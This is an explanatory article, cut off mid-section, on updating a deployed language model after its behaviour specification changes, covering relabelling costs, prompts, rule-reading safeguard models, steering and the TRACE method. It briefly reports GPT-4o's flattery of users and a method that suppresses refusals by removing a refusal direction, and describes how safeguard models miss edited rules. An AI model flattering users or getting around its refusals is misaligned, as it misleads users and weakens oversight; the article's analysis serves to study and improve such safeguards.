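# Revising a deployed AI model's behaviour without relabelling its training data

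## The task, and what full relabelling involves

A large language model gets its general abilities from pre-training, in which it learns to predict the next word across a huge body of text. *Beyond Static Models* (Chen, Sun and colleagues, 2026) explains that the resulting model can complete a passage but is poor at following instructions or holding a conversation. To teach it these skills, the developer then trains it on examples of good answers and on judgements about which of two answers is better. The judgements follow a specification, which is a set of written rules for how the model should behave, such as when to refuse, what to say about medicine, and which defaults a customer may override. Leading developers around the world have begun to publish their specifications, although *Emerging International Best Practices for AI Model Specs* (Kembery, Lambert and colleagues, 2026) finds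 little independent guidance on how to write one.

The rules change once the model is in use, because the developer changes its mind about a topic or users find a fault. By then, tens of thousands of recorded judgements reflect the old rules, and so does the model trained on them. The thorough remedy is full relabelling, in which people judge the whole preference dataset again under the new specification and the developer retrains the model on the result. This is slow and expensive, and every cheaper method assumes that most of the work is unnecessary.

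### How written rules become behaviour

Training usually begins with imitation. People, or another model, write answers that comply with the specification, and supervised fine-tuning teaches the model to reproduce them by minimising

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{SFT}} = -\,\mathbb{E}_{(x,y)}\big[\log \pi_\theta(y\mid x)\big]$$

Here $x$ is a prompt, $y$ is the example answer, and $\pi_\theta(y\mid x)$ is the probability that the model with adjustable parameters $\theta$ assigns to that answer. The symbol $\mathbb{E}$ is the average over the dataset. The loss falls as the example answers become more probable.

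Imitation requires someone to write good answers, and judging answers is much easier than writing them. Nathan Lambert's online textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* gives this as a core intuition for why comparison data works so well. The next stage therefore uses preference pairs. An annotator reads a prompt with two answers and marks the one that better fits the rules, which becomes $y_w$, while the other becomes $y_l$. Models can do this work too. Anthropic has its Claude models use their specification, which the company calls a constitution, to write training conversations and rank possible answers.

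The older way of learning from such pairs goes through a reward model, a separate model that gives each answer a score $r_\phi(x,y)$, where $\phi$ stands for the reward model's own parameters. The Bradley-Terry formula, which dates from 1952, turns two scores into the probability that an annotator prefers the first answer:

$$P(y_w \succ y_l \mid x) = \sigma\big(r_\phi(x,y_w) - r_\phi(x,y_l)\big), \qquad \sigma(z)=\frac{1}{1+e^{-z}}$$

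Equal scores give a probability of one half, and a lead of two points gives about 0.88. Training adjusts $\phi$ until the winners in the data come out as probable winners. The reward model then scores fresh answers from the main model, and reinforcement learning moves the main model towards high scores:

$$\max_\theta\; \mathbb{E}_{x,\;y\sim\pi_\theta}\big[r_\phi(x,y)\big] \;-\; \beta\,\mathrm{KL}\big(\pi_\theta \,\|\, \pi_{\text{ref}}\big), \qquad \mathrm{KL} = \mathbb{E}_{x,\;y\sim\pi_\theta}\left[\log\frac{\pi_\theta(y\mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y\mid x)}\right]$$

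The notation $y\sim\pi_\theta$ means that the answers come from the model in training. The reference model $\pi_{\text{ref}}$ is a frozen copy of the main model from before this stage. The KL divergence is zero when both models give every answer the same probability, and it grows as their probabilities move further apart. The positive number $\beta$ controls how strongly this divergence is penalised. Without this penalty, the main model would drift towards any odd text that happened to score highly.

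In 2023 Rafailov and colleagues showed that a developer can skip the reward model. The objective above has a known best solution $\pi^*$, and one can rearrange it to express the reward through the model itself:

$$r(x,y) = \beta\,\big[\log Z(x) + \log\pi^*(y\mid x) - \log\pi_{\text{ref}}(y\mid x)\big]$$

The term $Z(x)$ depends only on the prompt. Both answers in a pair share their prompt, so $Z(x)$ cancels when this reward goes into the Bradley-Terry formula. What remains is the loss for direct preference optimisation (DPO):

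$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{DPO}} = -\,\mathbb{E}_{(x,y_w,y_l)}\big[\log\sigma\big(s_\theta(x,y_w) - s_\theta(x,y_l)\big)\big], \qquad s_\theta(x,y) = \beta\,\big[\log\pi_\theta(y\mid x) - \log\pi_{\text{ref}}(y\mid x)\big]$$

Here $s_\theta(x,y)$, which is $\beta$ times the logarithm of the ratio between the two models' probabilities, replaces the reward model's score. It is positive when the model in training assigns an answer a higher probability than the reference model does. Minimising the loss raises the winner's probability relative to the loser's, with both measured against the reference model. In *Human or Synthetic?*, Banerjee, Mendes and colleagues (2026) compare what a fixed budget buys in human and machine labels. They use supervised fine-tuning on the winning answers, then DPO with $\beta = 0.1$ and the fine-tuned model as the reference.

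The specification enters the preference formulas only through the choice of which answer gets the subscript $w$, so when a revision reverses a judgement, the correction is to swap the two subscripts. The formulas also depend only on the difference between the two rewards, so adding ten points to both leaves the Bradley-Terry probability unchanged. If both answers in a pair break the new rules, no choice of winner can show that, and somebody has to supply a third answer.

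After training, the developer tests the model and releases it. Even then, its behaviour differs from the document. OpenAI acknowledges in *Inside our approach to the Model Spec* (2026) that training may lag behind updates to the specification and may accidentally teach something contrary to its rules. A model can also give the right answers in training for the wrong reasons and behave wrongly in situations the training data didn't cover.

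### What a revision does to the data

Specifications can change substantially. In January 2026 Anthropic replaced Claude's constitution, a list of standalone principles, with one that explains why Anthropic wants each kind of behaviour. Anthropic's view is that reasons carry over to unfamiliar situations better than rules alone do. The new constitution keeps some absolute prohibitions for especially high-stakes cases.

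OpenAI's *An updated Model Spec for more capable and beneficial AI* announced another such rewrite on 29 October 2026. The company reorganised its guidance around five values (faithfulness to human intent, harm minimisation, honesty and transparency, human agency, and care), adjusted some default behaviours and retired most of its detailed advice on style. The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz (2026) compared the two texts in *OpenAI Updates Its Model Spec* and found the new version close to the old one in philosophy and in practice. Most of the judgements that annotators made under the earlier text may therefore still be valid after a heavy rewrite, so the size of the edit is a poor guide to how much relabelling is needed.

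The kind of edit is a better guide. Tightening a rule forbids something the model used to do. Mowshowitz points to an example in the October revision, which notes that the model should not get around a prohibition by delegating the forbidden act. After such an edit, some answers that won comparisons in the preference data break the rules, and occasionally the answers they beat do too.

Loosening a rule permits something the model used to refuse. OpenAI did this in February 2025, when it wrote an explicit commitment to intellectual freedom into its Model Spec. Preference pairs that rank a refusal above a helpful answer on a newly permitted topic are now wrong. The old data may also contain few helpful answers to learn from, since a model that refuses a topic seldom writes anything good about it.

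A full reversal forbids what the old rule required. For example, a model that always had to close with a disclaimer must now never do so. The preferred and rejected responses swap labels in every pair that was decided by the old rule. The model's behaviour has to change drastically, but correcting the data is fairly simple because the response that is now right is usually already in the pair, labelled as rejected.

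Relabelling old pairs achieves little when a developer adds a new domain, because those pairs barely cover it. The developer needs new prompts instead. OpenAI, for example, has added rules for autonomous agents, for images and sound, and for users under eighteen as its products have grown.

When the developer is repairing a fault, the written rule may be sound. OpenAI treats it as a serious bug when training instils behaviour that conflicts with the Model Spec, and changes either the model or the document so that they match. Relabelling fixes the fault if bad labels caused it, but if the labels were right and the model generalised badly from them, people could judge every pair again and end up with the same dataset.

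### An assistant with 6,000 outdated pairs

Suppose an assistant was trained on 100,000 preference pairs. Under its old specification, it had to refuse questions about mental health but could discuss alternative remedies. Under the new one, it should give general self-help guidance on mental health, such as how to keep a regular sleep routine, and must not discuss alternative remedies.

In 4,000 pairs the verdict reverses, because a refusal beat sensible guidance or an answer recommending a herbal cure beat one that left it out. In another 2,000, both answers are now wrong, because both refuse or both discuss remedies. The other 94,000 pairs, about spreadsheets, travel plans and other topics, keep their verdicts. The developer knows none of these counts at the outset. The best argument for judging every pair is that a person or an automated system has to look at each one to find the 6,000.

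A hundred thousand pairs is a realistic size. Banerjee and colleagues list 93,000 pairs in TL;DR, an older public set of comparisons between summaries, and 18,000 in the more recent HelpSteer3. *How Humans Help LLMs* (2025) lists 83,000 in PKU-SafeRLHF, a dataset about harmless and helpful answers. Datasets can be much larger when models do most of the labelling. For *Skywork-Reward-V2*, Liu, Zeng and colleagues (2025) gathered 40 million pairs and kept 26 million.

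### Relabelling, step by step

Relabelling starts with guidelines, because a specification is rarely precise enough to settle an individual pair. Liu and colleagues gave their annotators general principles plus separate instructions for each type of task, for objective and subjective questions, and for different levels of controversy. A language model also drafted a note for each pair on what a good answer should contain, and the annotators corrected these notes for the pairs they verified. The guidelines for the invented assistant would have to specify where self-help guidance ends and treatment begins, and whether chamomile tea at bedtime is an alternative remedy. OpenAI's document clarifies such boundaries with short worked examples, which usually show a compliant and a non-compliant answer to the same hard prompt.

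Next the developer recruits annotators and trains them, preferably on a trial batch for which it has already decided the answers. Liu and colleagues used fewer than twenty people. Crowdsourcing divides the work among many more. In 2024 *Diverging Preferences* reported 189 annotators for the public dataset MultiPref and about 1,000 for HelpSteer2. The HelpSteer2 annotators labelled about 75 examples each on average, which leaves little opportunity to learn a subtle rule.

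The next step is to judge each pair, which took between ten seconds and five minutes in the Skywork project. Annotators could consult search engines and language models, and had to use a search engine when a question depended on facts, but they had to make the final decision themselves. They discarded pairs when they could not tell which answer was better.

Some pairs go to more than one person, so that the developer can measure agreement. MultiPref is unusually thorough: according to *Whose Gold?* (2026), two crowdworkers and two screened experts judged each of its 10,461 pairs. The raw percentage of matching judgements flatters the annotators, since two people tossing coins would match half the time. Cohen's kappa corrects for this:

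$$\kappa = \frac{p_o - p_e}{1 - p_e}$$

where $p_o$ is the observed rate of agreement and $p_e$ the rate that chance would produce. A value of 1 means perfect agreement and 0 means no better than chance. Two of the researchers behind *Human or Synthetic?* independently judged 50 comparisons for each of two tasks. On general helpfulness they agreed on 80% (kappa 0.58), and on summaries on only 60% (kappa 0.21). Fifty items is a small sample, but these were people who had designed the study and shared one set of instructions.

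After relabelling, the developer retrains the model. To remove the influence of the old labels, they should start from a copy saved before preference training, because those labels shaped the current model's behaviour. They should also use the whole dataset, because training on a small set of human labels can make a model worse. When Banerjee and colleagues trained the 7-billion-parameter Qwen-2.5 on 230 human-labelled summary pairs, its win rate against reference summaries fell from 41% to 20%, and it took about 6,000 pairs to return to the starting level.

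Computing costs very little for a small model. In *Balancing the Budget*, Raghavendra, Kang and Ritter (2025) fine-tuned an 8-billion-parameter model on 10,000 examples in about an hour, on a graphics processor that rented for $1.75 an hour. They used LoRA, which trains a small set of added weights and leaves the original weights unchanged. At that rate, 100,000 examples would take about ten hours and cost about $17.50. DPO needs more computing because each pair contains two answers, and the reference model has to process both too. A commercial assistant may also be many times larger, which would add to the cost. The last step is to test the model on the new rules and on everything that should not have changed.

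### The price in money and time

Published prices for a single human judgement differ by a factor of fifteen or more. Liu and colleagues put theirs at $0.10 to $0.70 a pair and use $0.50 when they show others how to plan a budget. Banerjee and colleagues estimate $1.30 to $1.55 by dividing what a 2022 project paid its crowdworkers by the number of samples it collected. Those workers also held the conversations they rated, so the figure is probably high for judging existing answers. *CrowdAgent* (2025) cites the lowest price, $0.015 for a simple item on a Chinese crowdsourcing platform. It also gives an example in which five annotators, paid $15 an hour, each spend ten seconds on an item, which comes to about $0.21 per item. A 2021 estimate was $0.50 to $1.00.

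None of these prices is for expert work, and rules about mental health call for some expertise. Assuming a clinician charges $120 an hour and spends five minutes on each pair, the longest that any Skywork annotation took, each comparison would cost $10.

Judge models, which are language models prompted by a developer to decide which answer complies, cost far less. Banerjee and colleagues had the open model Qwen-3-32B vote 32 times on every pair, with the order of the answers shuffled, and took the majority. At commercial rates from July 2026, judging about 106,000 helpfulness pairs cost $1,053 and about 110,000 summary pairs cost $2,112. That is one to two cents a pair, or $0.0003 to $0.0006 a vote. But their prompts were short, at roughly 280 to 690 tokens (word fragments) per vote. Including 5,000 tokens of rules in every prompt would add about 4.6 cents a pair at the same input rate.

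Applied to the invented assistant's 100,000 pairs, the figures come out as follows.

| Who judges | Price per pair | Total | Where the price comes from |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trained annotators, one judgement | $0.10–0.70 | $10,000–70,000 | Liu and colleagues |
| Crowdworkers, one judgement | $1.30–1.55 | $130,000–155,000 | Banerjee and colleagues, from 2022 pay |
| Clinicians, one judgement | $10 | $1,000,000 | Assumed wage and time |
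| Judge model, 32 votes, short prompt | $0.010–0.019 | $1,000–1,900 | Banerjee and colleagues |
| Judge model, 32 votes, 5,000 tokens of rules | $0.056–0.066 | $5,600–6,600 | The same rates, assumed length |

A careful developer would collect more than one human judgement per pair. Suppose two people judge every pair and a third settles disagreements. At $0.50 a judgement, the first two rounds cost $100,000. The third round adds $10,000 if the annotators agree on 80% of pairs, and $20,000 if they agree on 60%. The 2,000 pairs with two wrong answers need replacement answers, which cost $40,000 if each takes ten minutes of the assumed clinician's time. The total is $150,000 to $160,000. At $1.30 a judgement, it is $326,000 to $352,000. Neither total includes the staff who write the guidelines and run the project. Lambert's textbook gives a figure of hundreds of thousands or millions of dollars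 for getting the most out of human data over repeated rounds of training, so the order of magnitude of these totals is plausible.

Time may be the harder constraint. The Skywork annotators produced 2,000 to 3,000 judgements a week, and the project lasted about nine months. At that pace, judging 100,000 pairs once would take 33 to 50 weeks, and the plan with two or three judgements per pair would take well over a year. Ten times as many annotators, close to the 189 who worked on MultiPref, could finish that plan in two or three months if the developer could train them all to interpret the rules the same way.

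### Why pay for it, and how it can still fail

The developer is paying mainly for consistent data. If it adds new pairs but leaves the outdated judgements in place, the training set rewards a refusal in one pair and penalises a near-identical refusal in another. In early experiments, Liu and colleagues found that reward models trained on such opposed preferences tended to rely on irrelevant features, such as formatting. They did not study this closely and present it only as a lesson from practice, but it fits the formulas, because a reward model trained to predict the preferred answer will use other features of the data when the answer's content no longer predicts the preference.

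Full relabelling also provides a standard of comparison for cheaper methods, such as the TRACE procedure for reusing old judgements. A model retrained on completely rejudged data shows what the new rules produce when every label follows them, and a cheaper method can be judged by how closely its results match that model's.

That standard is only as good as the new labels. *The Realignment Problem*, which proposes TRACE, says re-annotation tends to suffer from ambiguous guidelines, annotators whose reading of the rules drifts as they work, and consistency that declines as the job grows. Liu and colleagues relabelled part of their verified dataset with several methods and counted how often each reproduced the original label. People working without language-model tools matched it on 81% of objective questions and 76% of subjective ones. Language models alone matched it on 75% and 63%. Models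 that saw similar human-labelled examples before each decision did best, at 93% and 84%.

At the unaided human rates, relabelling the assistant's data would change the labels of about 18,000 to 23,000 of the 94,000 pairs that the revision does not affect, compared with the 4,000 labels that the developer meant to reverse. These figures somewhat overstate the damage, because a third judgement removes many of the accidental changes, some changes will correct old mistakes, and accidental changes do not consistently favour one behaviour as the intended ones do. Still, relabelling an unaffected pair risks making its label worse, and there are more than fifteen unaffected pairs for every affected one.

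The choice of annotators also matters. *Whose Gold?* finds that crowdworkers and experts disagree widely about individual pairs, but can still rank models the same way when there are only a few to compare. A developer who tests new annotators by checking that they rank its models in the same order as before could therefore miss the disagreement. This is a real risk for the assistant, since a crowdworker and a clinician may well differ over what counts as general guidance.

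Human labels are not always better than machine labels. Banerjee and colleagues found that training on SHP, a dataset that infers preferences from Reddit votes, left all three models they tested worse than no training at all. At every budget where they trained on both kinds of data, machine-labelled pairs did at least as well as human-labelled ones. Human labels overtook them on helpfulness only at $13,000, and only for two of the three models. Those tests measured general quality, which a judge model can assess using common notions of a good answer. It can't rely on those notions alone to apply a newly drawn line between self-help and treatment, so its labels need checking against those of people who know the rule. The Qwen Team's *Qwen3Guard Technical Report* (2025) describes a similar check for safety labels, in which the combined votes of several models were compared with a small set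 of human labels and reached an F1 score (a balance of missed cases and false alarms, with a maximum of 1) above 0.9.

Finally, the rules may change again before the annotators finish. OpenAI usually writes its Model Spec to be no more than three months ahead of how its models behave. A developer on that schedule would probably revise its specification during a nine-month relabelling, so some of the labels would be based on an old version.

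## Changing behaviour without training

A developer can change a model's behaviour within hours by changing the text it is given or by having a second model check its answers. With more technical effort, the developer can alter the model's internal calculations as it generates text. None of these methods changes the weights, so the old behaviour returns as soon as the developer stops using them. They are the usual first response to a fault. In April 2025, for example, OpenAI edited GPT-4o's instructions to curb its flattery before withdrawing the update that had caused it.

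### New rules in the system prompt

The system prompt is text that the developer places before every conversation, usually hidden from the user. A language model calculates each next word from everything before it, so adding a prompt $s$ changes the distribution of answers from $\pi_\theta(y\mid x)$ to $\pi_\theta(y\mid s,x)$ without changing the model's weights $\theta$. For the invented assistant, the addition might be 300 tokens long, enough to state the two new rules and define where treatment begins.

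The model processes these tokens on every request. At the input price behind Banerjee and colleagues' judge-model costs, about 29 cents per million tokens, 300 tokens add about $90 per million requests. A full specification of 5,000 tokens adds about $1,400 per million requests, which would reach the $150,000 estimate for full relabelling after roughly 100 million requests. Providers charge more per token for larger models, but they often discount text that repeats at the start of every prompt.

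Reliability is usually a bigger problem than price. *Prompt Design at Scale* (2026) tested five models on writing short essays under 10 to 160 simultaneous rules, most of which required or banned particular words. By 80 rules, almost no essays from any model obeyed every rule, however the list was formatted.

This result is less serious than it sounds. If a model follows each rule with probability $p$, independently of the others, it follows all $N$ rules with probability $p^N$. With $p = 0.95$, this probability is 60% for 10 rules and less than 2% for 80. All 80 rules also applied to the same essay, whereas only a few of the rules in a specification apply to a question about anxiety. The result matters most for standing instructions on tone and format, which apply to every answer and compete with whatever the developer adds.

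The number and order of instructions also affect compliance. *Deconstructing Instruction-Following* (2026) found that compliance drops in nearly all models once a prompt contains more than 15 constraints. Llama, Qwen3 and DeepSeek models followed the early constraints more reliably, while Gemini and Claude models did better with the late ones. Repeating an instruction at the end of the prompt often brings compliance back to 90–100%, according to the review *Instruction Capacity* (2026). Contradictory instructions do further harm. *Prompt Governance?* (2026), a review of research on system-level instructions, cites work in which models sometimes followed a lower-priority instruction more reliably than one marked as more important. The assistant's developer should therefore delete any old line about refusing mental health questions, since an exception further down may not override it.

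Some kinds of rule are also harder to convey in a prompt. *Faithful Where It Can Be Checked* (2026) audited a GPT-4o chatbot that guided people through reflection exercises in a randomised trial. The chatbot followed a two-sentence limit in 72% of replies and used its scripted ending in 98% of sessions, but it followed none of the rules about how to behave, such as challenging the participant. Precise wording helped when compliance could be counted. Replies averaged 3.8 sentences under "avoid long responses" and 2.3 under the two-sentence limit. The audit covered one 2024 model under two prompts, so newer models may do better. Still, a ban on naming remedies resembles the rules that worked, while "give general guidance without straying into treatment" resembles those that failed. The developer could make the latter more concrete by asking for a few everyday habits and forbidding diagnoses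 and advice on medication.

### Extra context only when it is needed

Adding text only to the conversations that need it can keep prompts short. OpenAI's *Helping ChatGPT better recognize context in sensitive conversations* (2026) describes a system that does this for suicide, self-harm and harm to others. When a conversation contains signs of serious risk, a model trained for safety reasoning writes a short factual note, called a safety summary. ChatGPT uses the note in a later conversation only if the note is relevant to a serious safety concern, and OpenAI keeps it for a limited time. With the note as context, a request that looks harmless by itself may need a more careful answer. Psychiatrists and psychologists advised on when to write a summary and how long it should remain relevant.

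In OpenAI's internal tests of difficult cases spread over several conversations, GPT-5.5 Instant's rate of safe responses improved by 39% for suicide and self-harm and by 52% for harm to others. OpenAI doesn't give the starting rates. If the 39% is a relative gain, it could mean a rise from 30% to 42% or from 70% to 97%. The summaries scored 4.93 out of 5 for relevance but 4.34 for factual accuracy, so their main weakness seems to be factual errors. In everyday chats, users had no meaningful preference between answers written with and without summaries. OpenAI also trained ChatGPT to use the summaries carefully, so a developer who adds them to a model without that training may gain less.

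The invented assistant needs only a simple version. A small classifier could recognise health questions and attach the new rules only to those conversations. The rules would then add no processing to requests about spreadsheets, and the ban on remedies could not affect a recipe that uses ginger. The assistant would still show its old behaviour on any health question the classifier missed.

### Safeguard models that read the rules

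A safeguard model checks the requests sent to another model, or that model's answers, and can block them. Older safeguards learned a fixed list of forbidden categories, so a new rule required new labels and more training. Newer ones read the rules together with the content, and developers hope to change their decisions by editing the rules.

OpenAI's *Technical Report* (2025) introduced two open-weight models of this type, gpt-oss-safeguard-120b and gpt-oss-safeguard-20b, which reason through the supplied rules before labelling anything. In an internal test, each model received several sets of rules at once, and a label counted as correct only if it was right under every set. The 120b model scored 46.3%, compared with 43.2% for the general model gpt-5-thinking and 32.5% for the model it was built from. OpenAI adds that classifiers trained on tens of thousands of good labels can still do better.

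Reasoning about every item is also slow and takes a lot of computing power. OpenAI uses smaller classifiers to choose what its internal reasoning safeguard should examine, and sometimes runs the check without delaying the answer. Maginative's *OpenAI Releases Open-Weight Safety Models That Rewrite Policy Rules on the Fly* reports that safety reasoning used as much as 16% of OpenAI's total computing in recent launches.

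A developer who wants to know whether a safeguard follows an edited rule has to keep the content the same and change the rules. Researchers at Ant Group did this in *SingGuard* (2026), which presents a family of safeguards for text and images. They trained SingGuard on examples paired with several versions of the rules, including broader ones, narrower ones and ones with exemptions, and worked out the correct label for each version. In its slow mode, the model gives a first verdict, checks the rules one by one and then gives a final verdict. Early training had made the reasoning prone to justify the first verdict, so the researchers excluded that verdict from the reinforcement learning updates.

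The test covers four situations, with 500 examples of each. Qwen3-VL-8B is a general model that reads the same rules.

| Effect of the new rules | SingGuard, slow mode | Qwen3-VL-8B |
|---|---|---|
| Forbidden content stays forbidden | 75.8% | 52.4% |
| Allowed content stays allowed | 91.6% | 94.4% |
| Forbidden content becomes allowed | 72.2% | 73.8% |
| Allowed content becomes forbidden | 57.0% | 38.0% |
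| Average accuracy | 74.2% | 64.7% |

The special training made SingGuard much better at enforcing prohibitions and slightly worse at recognising what is allowed. SingGuard still missed 43% of the newly forbidden content. Slow mode took 7.28 seconds per item. A fast mode without reasoning took 0.43 seconds and averaged 72.0%, while a hybrid that reasons only when its first verdict is uncertain took 0.67 seconds and averaged 73.8%. The hybrid is clearly the better choice for a live assistant.

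Suppose 3,000 of the invented assistant's next 100,000 answers discuss alternative remedies. At the slow mode's rates, the safeguard would block 1,710 of them and miss 1,290. It would also wrongly block about 8,100 of the other 97,000. That figure is probably far too high, because the test examples come from safety datasets and answers such as travel plans are easier to clear. Checking only health conversations would avoid most of these wrongful blocks. But a safeguard can't write the mental health guidance that the assistant still refuses to give, so it helps with only half of the revision.

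A safeguard can also score well without paying much attention to the rules. Li, Zhao and Xiao (2026), in *LPG*, took content that broke a rule, deleted only that rule from the list and counted how often the verdict changed to safe, as it should. The general model Qwen3-4B changed its verdict in 64% of cases, or 82% when it reasoned first. DynaGuard-8B, a safeguard trained specifically to apply rules written by its users, did so in only 36%. Reordering the rules also lowered DynaGuard's accuracy by 7.4 points. It seems to have learned in training what bad content usually looks like, and to rely on that more than on the list. Li and colleagues designed the training data for their own safeguard so that no list of rules appears twice.

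An image safeguard's score can depend heavily on which rules it is tested on. *PolicyShiftGuard* (2026) reports that the safeguard SafeGuard-VL has an F1 score of 62.5 out of 100 on one group of rule families and 39.5 on another, which the benchmark's designers had held out of their own training data.

*RePolicy* (Jiang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) presents a safeguard for agents, which are AI systems that take actions with software tools. The safeguard must find the relevant rules in a library, where each set of rules has a short description of its scope. It picks the sets that seem to apply, reads them in full and then judges a record of the agent's actions. During training, the researchers shuffled the library, changed its labels and added decoys so that the model could not memorise where the right rules were.

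RePolicy, with only 4 billion parameters, averaged an F1 score of 88.2 across six benchmarks, against 84.2 for Claude Sonnet 4.6. A version trained without the selection step still reached 85.8, and the main experiments don't test the same actions under different rules. So although RePolicy is evidently good at spotting unsafe actions, these scores don't show whether its verdicts would change after a rule is edited. Jiang and colleagues also assume that the library contains a suitable rule, which may not be true just after a revision.

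Rules that interact are even harder for models to apply. In *SafePyramid*, Zhang, He and colleagues (2026) asked models to list every rule that a conversation had broken. GPT-5.5 gave exactly the right list in 54.0% of cases when each rule stood alone, 35.3% when the rules included exceptions and conditions, and 12.9% when they relied on invented concepts. An exact match is a strict standard because the average conversation broke about six rules.

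Having the model judge each rule separately can help. On the rules with exceptions, gpt-oss-safeguard-120b gave 2.0% exact answers when it read the whole set, and 42.3% when it judged one rule at a time with the relevant context arranged by the researchers. With about 29 rules per conversation, this takes about 29 calls instead of one. Zhang and colleagues also found that GPT-5.5 could treat a claim as endorsed by the chatbot when the chatbot had only quoted or denied it. This error would affect the invented assistant, which may have to name a herbal cure when explaining that it cannot discuss it.

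### Steering activations and mixing outputs

A developer with access to the weights can also intervene inside the model. Activation steering changes the activations, which are the lists of numbers that each layer passes to the next:

$$h' = h + \alpha v$$

Here $h$ is the activation at a chosen layer, $v$ is a direction associated with some behaviour, and $\alpha$ sets the strength and sign of the change. Developers typically find $v$ by comparing average activations on two sets of prompts, such as those the model refuses and those it answers. In 2024 Arditi and colleagues found a single such direction for refusal in each of 13 open chat models. Removing it suppressed refusals of harmful requests, and adding it made the models refuse harmless ones.

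That result shows why steering is a poor fit for the invented assistant. A general refusal direction does not separate questions about sleep and stress from requests that the specification still forbids, so weakening it would reduce refusals of both. Restricting the change to mental health conversations would preserve refusals on other topics, but it would weaken them where a user might ask about methods of self-harm.

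Decoding-time realignment works on the model's output instead. Liu, Guo and colleagues (2024), in *Decoding-time Realignment of Language Models*, started from the formula behind DPO, which expresses the reward through the ratio of the trained model's probabilities to the reference model's. If $\pi^*_\beta$ is the best solution for a given $\beta$, then replacing $\beta$ with $\beta/\lambda$ raises that ratio to the power $\lambda$:

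$$\pi^*_{\beta/\lambda}(y\mid x) \;\propto\; \pi_{\text{ref}}(y\mid x)\left[\frac{\pi^*_\beta(y\mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y\mid x)}\right]^{\lambda}$$

A developer could therefore imitate a model trained with a different $\beta$ without training it. Calculating this for whole answers would mean adding up every possible answer, so the method approximates it one token at a time:

$$p_t = \operatorname{softmax}\big[\lambda\,h_t^{\text{aligned}} + (1-\lambda)\,h_t^{\text{ref}}\big]$$

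In this formula, $h_t$ stands for each model's raw scores for the possible next tokens, and softmax turns the combined scores into probabilities. Setting $\lambda = 0$ gives the reference model and $\lambda = 1$ the aligned one, while larger values exaggerate the effects of alignment training. At $\lambda = 10$, an example answer about fake credit cards began to lose coherence. Running two models doubles the decoding time and memory. Averaging their weights avoids this but gives worse results.

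The method can only make the old preferences stronger or weaker. The same training taught the invented assistant to refuse mental health questions and to discuss remedies, so raising $\lambda$ would strengthen both behaviours, and lowering it would weaken both, along with the rest of its trained behaviour. Liu, Guo and colleagues also suggest using the method to find promising values of $\beta$ before retraining, which would be more useful here.

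### What a failed prompt reveals

Even a developer who intends to retrain should try the new rules in a prompt first. If the model follows them, it already has the ability, and training can teach it to do so without the prompt. If it still fails, either the model cannot apply the rules or the rules do not express what the developer wants.

*PolicyBank* (Choi, Yoon and colleagues, 2026) separates these two kinds of failure in simulated customer service. One airline rule offers compensation when an eligible passenger complains about a delay "and wants to change or cancel". The airline means to compensate eligible passengers who complain, whether or not they change their plans. An agent that follows the text denies the money to someone who only complains, and following the text more closely would not correct this error.

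With the flawed rules in its prompt, Gemini 3 Pro succeeded on 1% of airline tasks that depended on gaps in those rules, compared with 66% of ordinary tasks. When people clarified each rule precisely, success on the gap tasks rose to 90%. The model already had the necessary ability, and relabelling under the original wording would not have revealed it.

PolicyBank tries to produce these clarifications automatically. The agent keeps a memory of how it should interpret the rules for each action, including when they apply and which facts to check, and looks up the relevant entries during a conversation. After each test task, a second model compares the record of the conversation with the developer's feedback, then adds an entry, revises one or leaves the memory unchanged. This raised success on the gap tasks to 74%, although the agent succeeded in all four attempts at a task only 48% of the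 time.

The developer still has to explain what should have happened, because the success rate was only 31% when feedback only marked each task as passed or failed. Revisions to the memory can also overcorrect. One widened a refund rule so far that the agent allowed an ineligible cancellation, and feedback on that task led to a narrower version. Choi and colleagues intend the process for testing before release, when such a mistake doesn't harm customers.

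For the invented assistant, the developer could write 200 test prompts: 60 about mental health, 60 about remedies, 30 that combine them, such as whether lavender helps with panic attacks, and 50 about unrelated topics. The developer would run each prompt several times, first with the old instructions and then with only the new rules. If the assistant gives sound advice about sleep and stress with only the new rules, it has the ability. If it stops when the developer restores the rest of the usual system prompt, the cause is probably crowding or a contradiction.

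If the assistant refuses even with the new rules alone, the developer should replace "general self-help guidance" with a clearer boundary and a few worked examples. If that helps, the wording was at fault. If not, the assistant probably needs training on good answers. The people who wrote the rules may also disagree about the right answer to the lavender prompts, and they would need to settle that before anyone labels more data.

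If a prompt succeeds, the assistant can also use it to write new answers for the 2,000 pairs in which both existing answers are wrong. Clinicians can check these drafts faster than they could write the answers themselves.

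## Reusing old preference data under new rules

When a prompt is too unreliable or too expensive to process with every request, the developer has to train the model. Most labels in the existing preference dataset are still right, and swapping the winner and loser corrects many of the others.

TRACE (Triage and Re-align by Alignment Conflict Evaluation) is a method for reusing this data without new human labels. *The Realignment Problem* introduced it in a November 2025 preprint, and its designers presented a revised version in 2026 at ICML, a major machine learning conference. TRACE needs the original preference pairs. The preprint also assumes that the old rules exist in writing, although the procedure uses only the new ones. A developer revising its own model has both the pairs and the old rules, but a company that adapted someone else's open model often has neither, so it can make little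 use of TRACE.

### Sorting the pairs

A judge model checks separately whether each answer in a pair complies with the new specification. The experiments used GPT-4o as the judge. The two verdicts determine how TRACE uses the pair.

| Old winner | Old loser | What TRACE does | Example from the invented assistant |
|---|---|---|---|
| Breaks the new rules | Complies | Inverts the pair, so that the loser becomes the winner | A refusal beat advice about sleep |
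| Breaks the new rules | Breaks the new rules | Punishes both answers by making them less likely | A refusal beat another refusal |
| Complies | Either | Retains the pair to keep the model's behaviour steady | One spreadsheet formula beat another |

When the old winner is wrong under the new rules, the loser still needs checking, because it may be wrong too. The preprint's term for assuming that the loser must be right is the "false dichotomy problem". Swapping the labels would be correct in 4,000 of the invented assistant's 6,000 outdated pairs. In the other 2,000, it would teach the model to prefer one refusal over another, or one herbal cure over another.

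However, a response can comply with the new rules and still be poor. Some advice about sleep may have been vague or badly written, and TRACE will still mark it as preferred to a refusal. That preference is correct under the new rules, but it gives the model no example of good advice.

Loosened rules cause a different problem. Suppose the new specification allowed guidance on mental health without requiring it. A refusal would still comply, and according to the conference slides for *The Realignment Problem*, TRACE retains a pair when both answers comply. TRACE would therefore preserve the refusals that the developer wanted to reduce. To avoid this, the specification has to make an unnecessary refusal a violation, as the assistant's does by requiring guidance.

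Sorting the assistant's 100,000 pairs is cheap. It takes 200,000 verdicts, and having a judge model read 5,000 tokens of rules for each verdict would cost about $290 at the input price used earlier.

### Training on each kind of pair

Training starts from the deployed model, which also serves as the frozen reference model. The losses for inverted and punished pairs use the log-ratio from the DPO formula, without the factor $\beta$:

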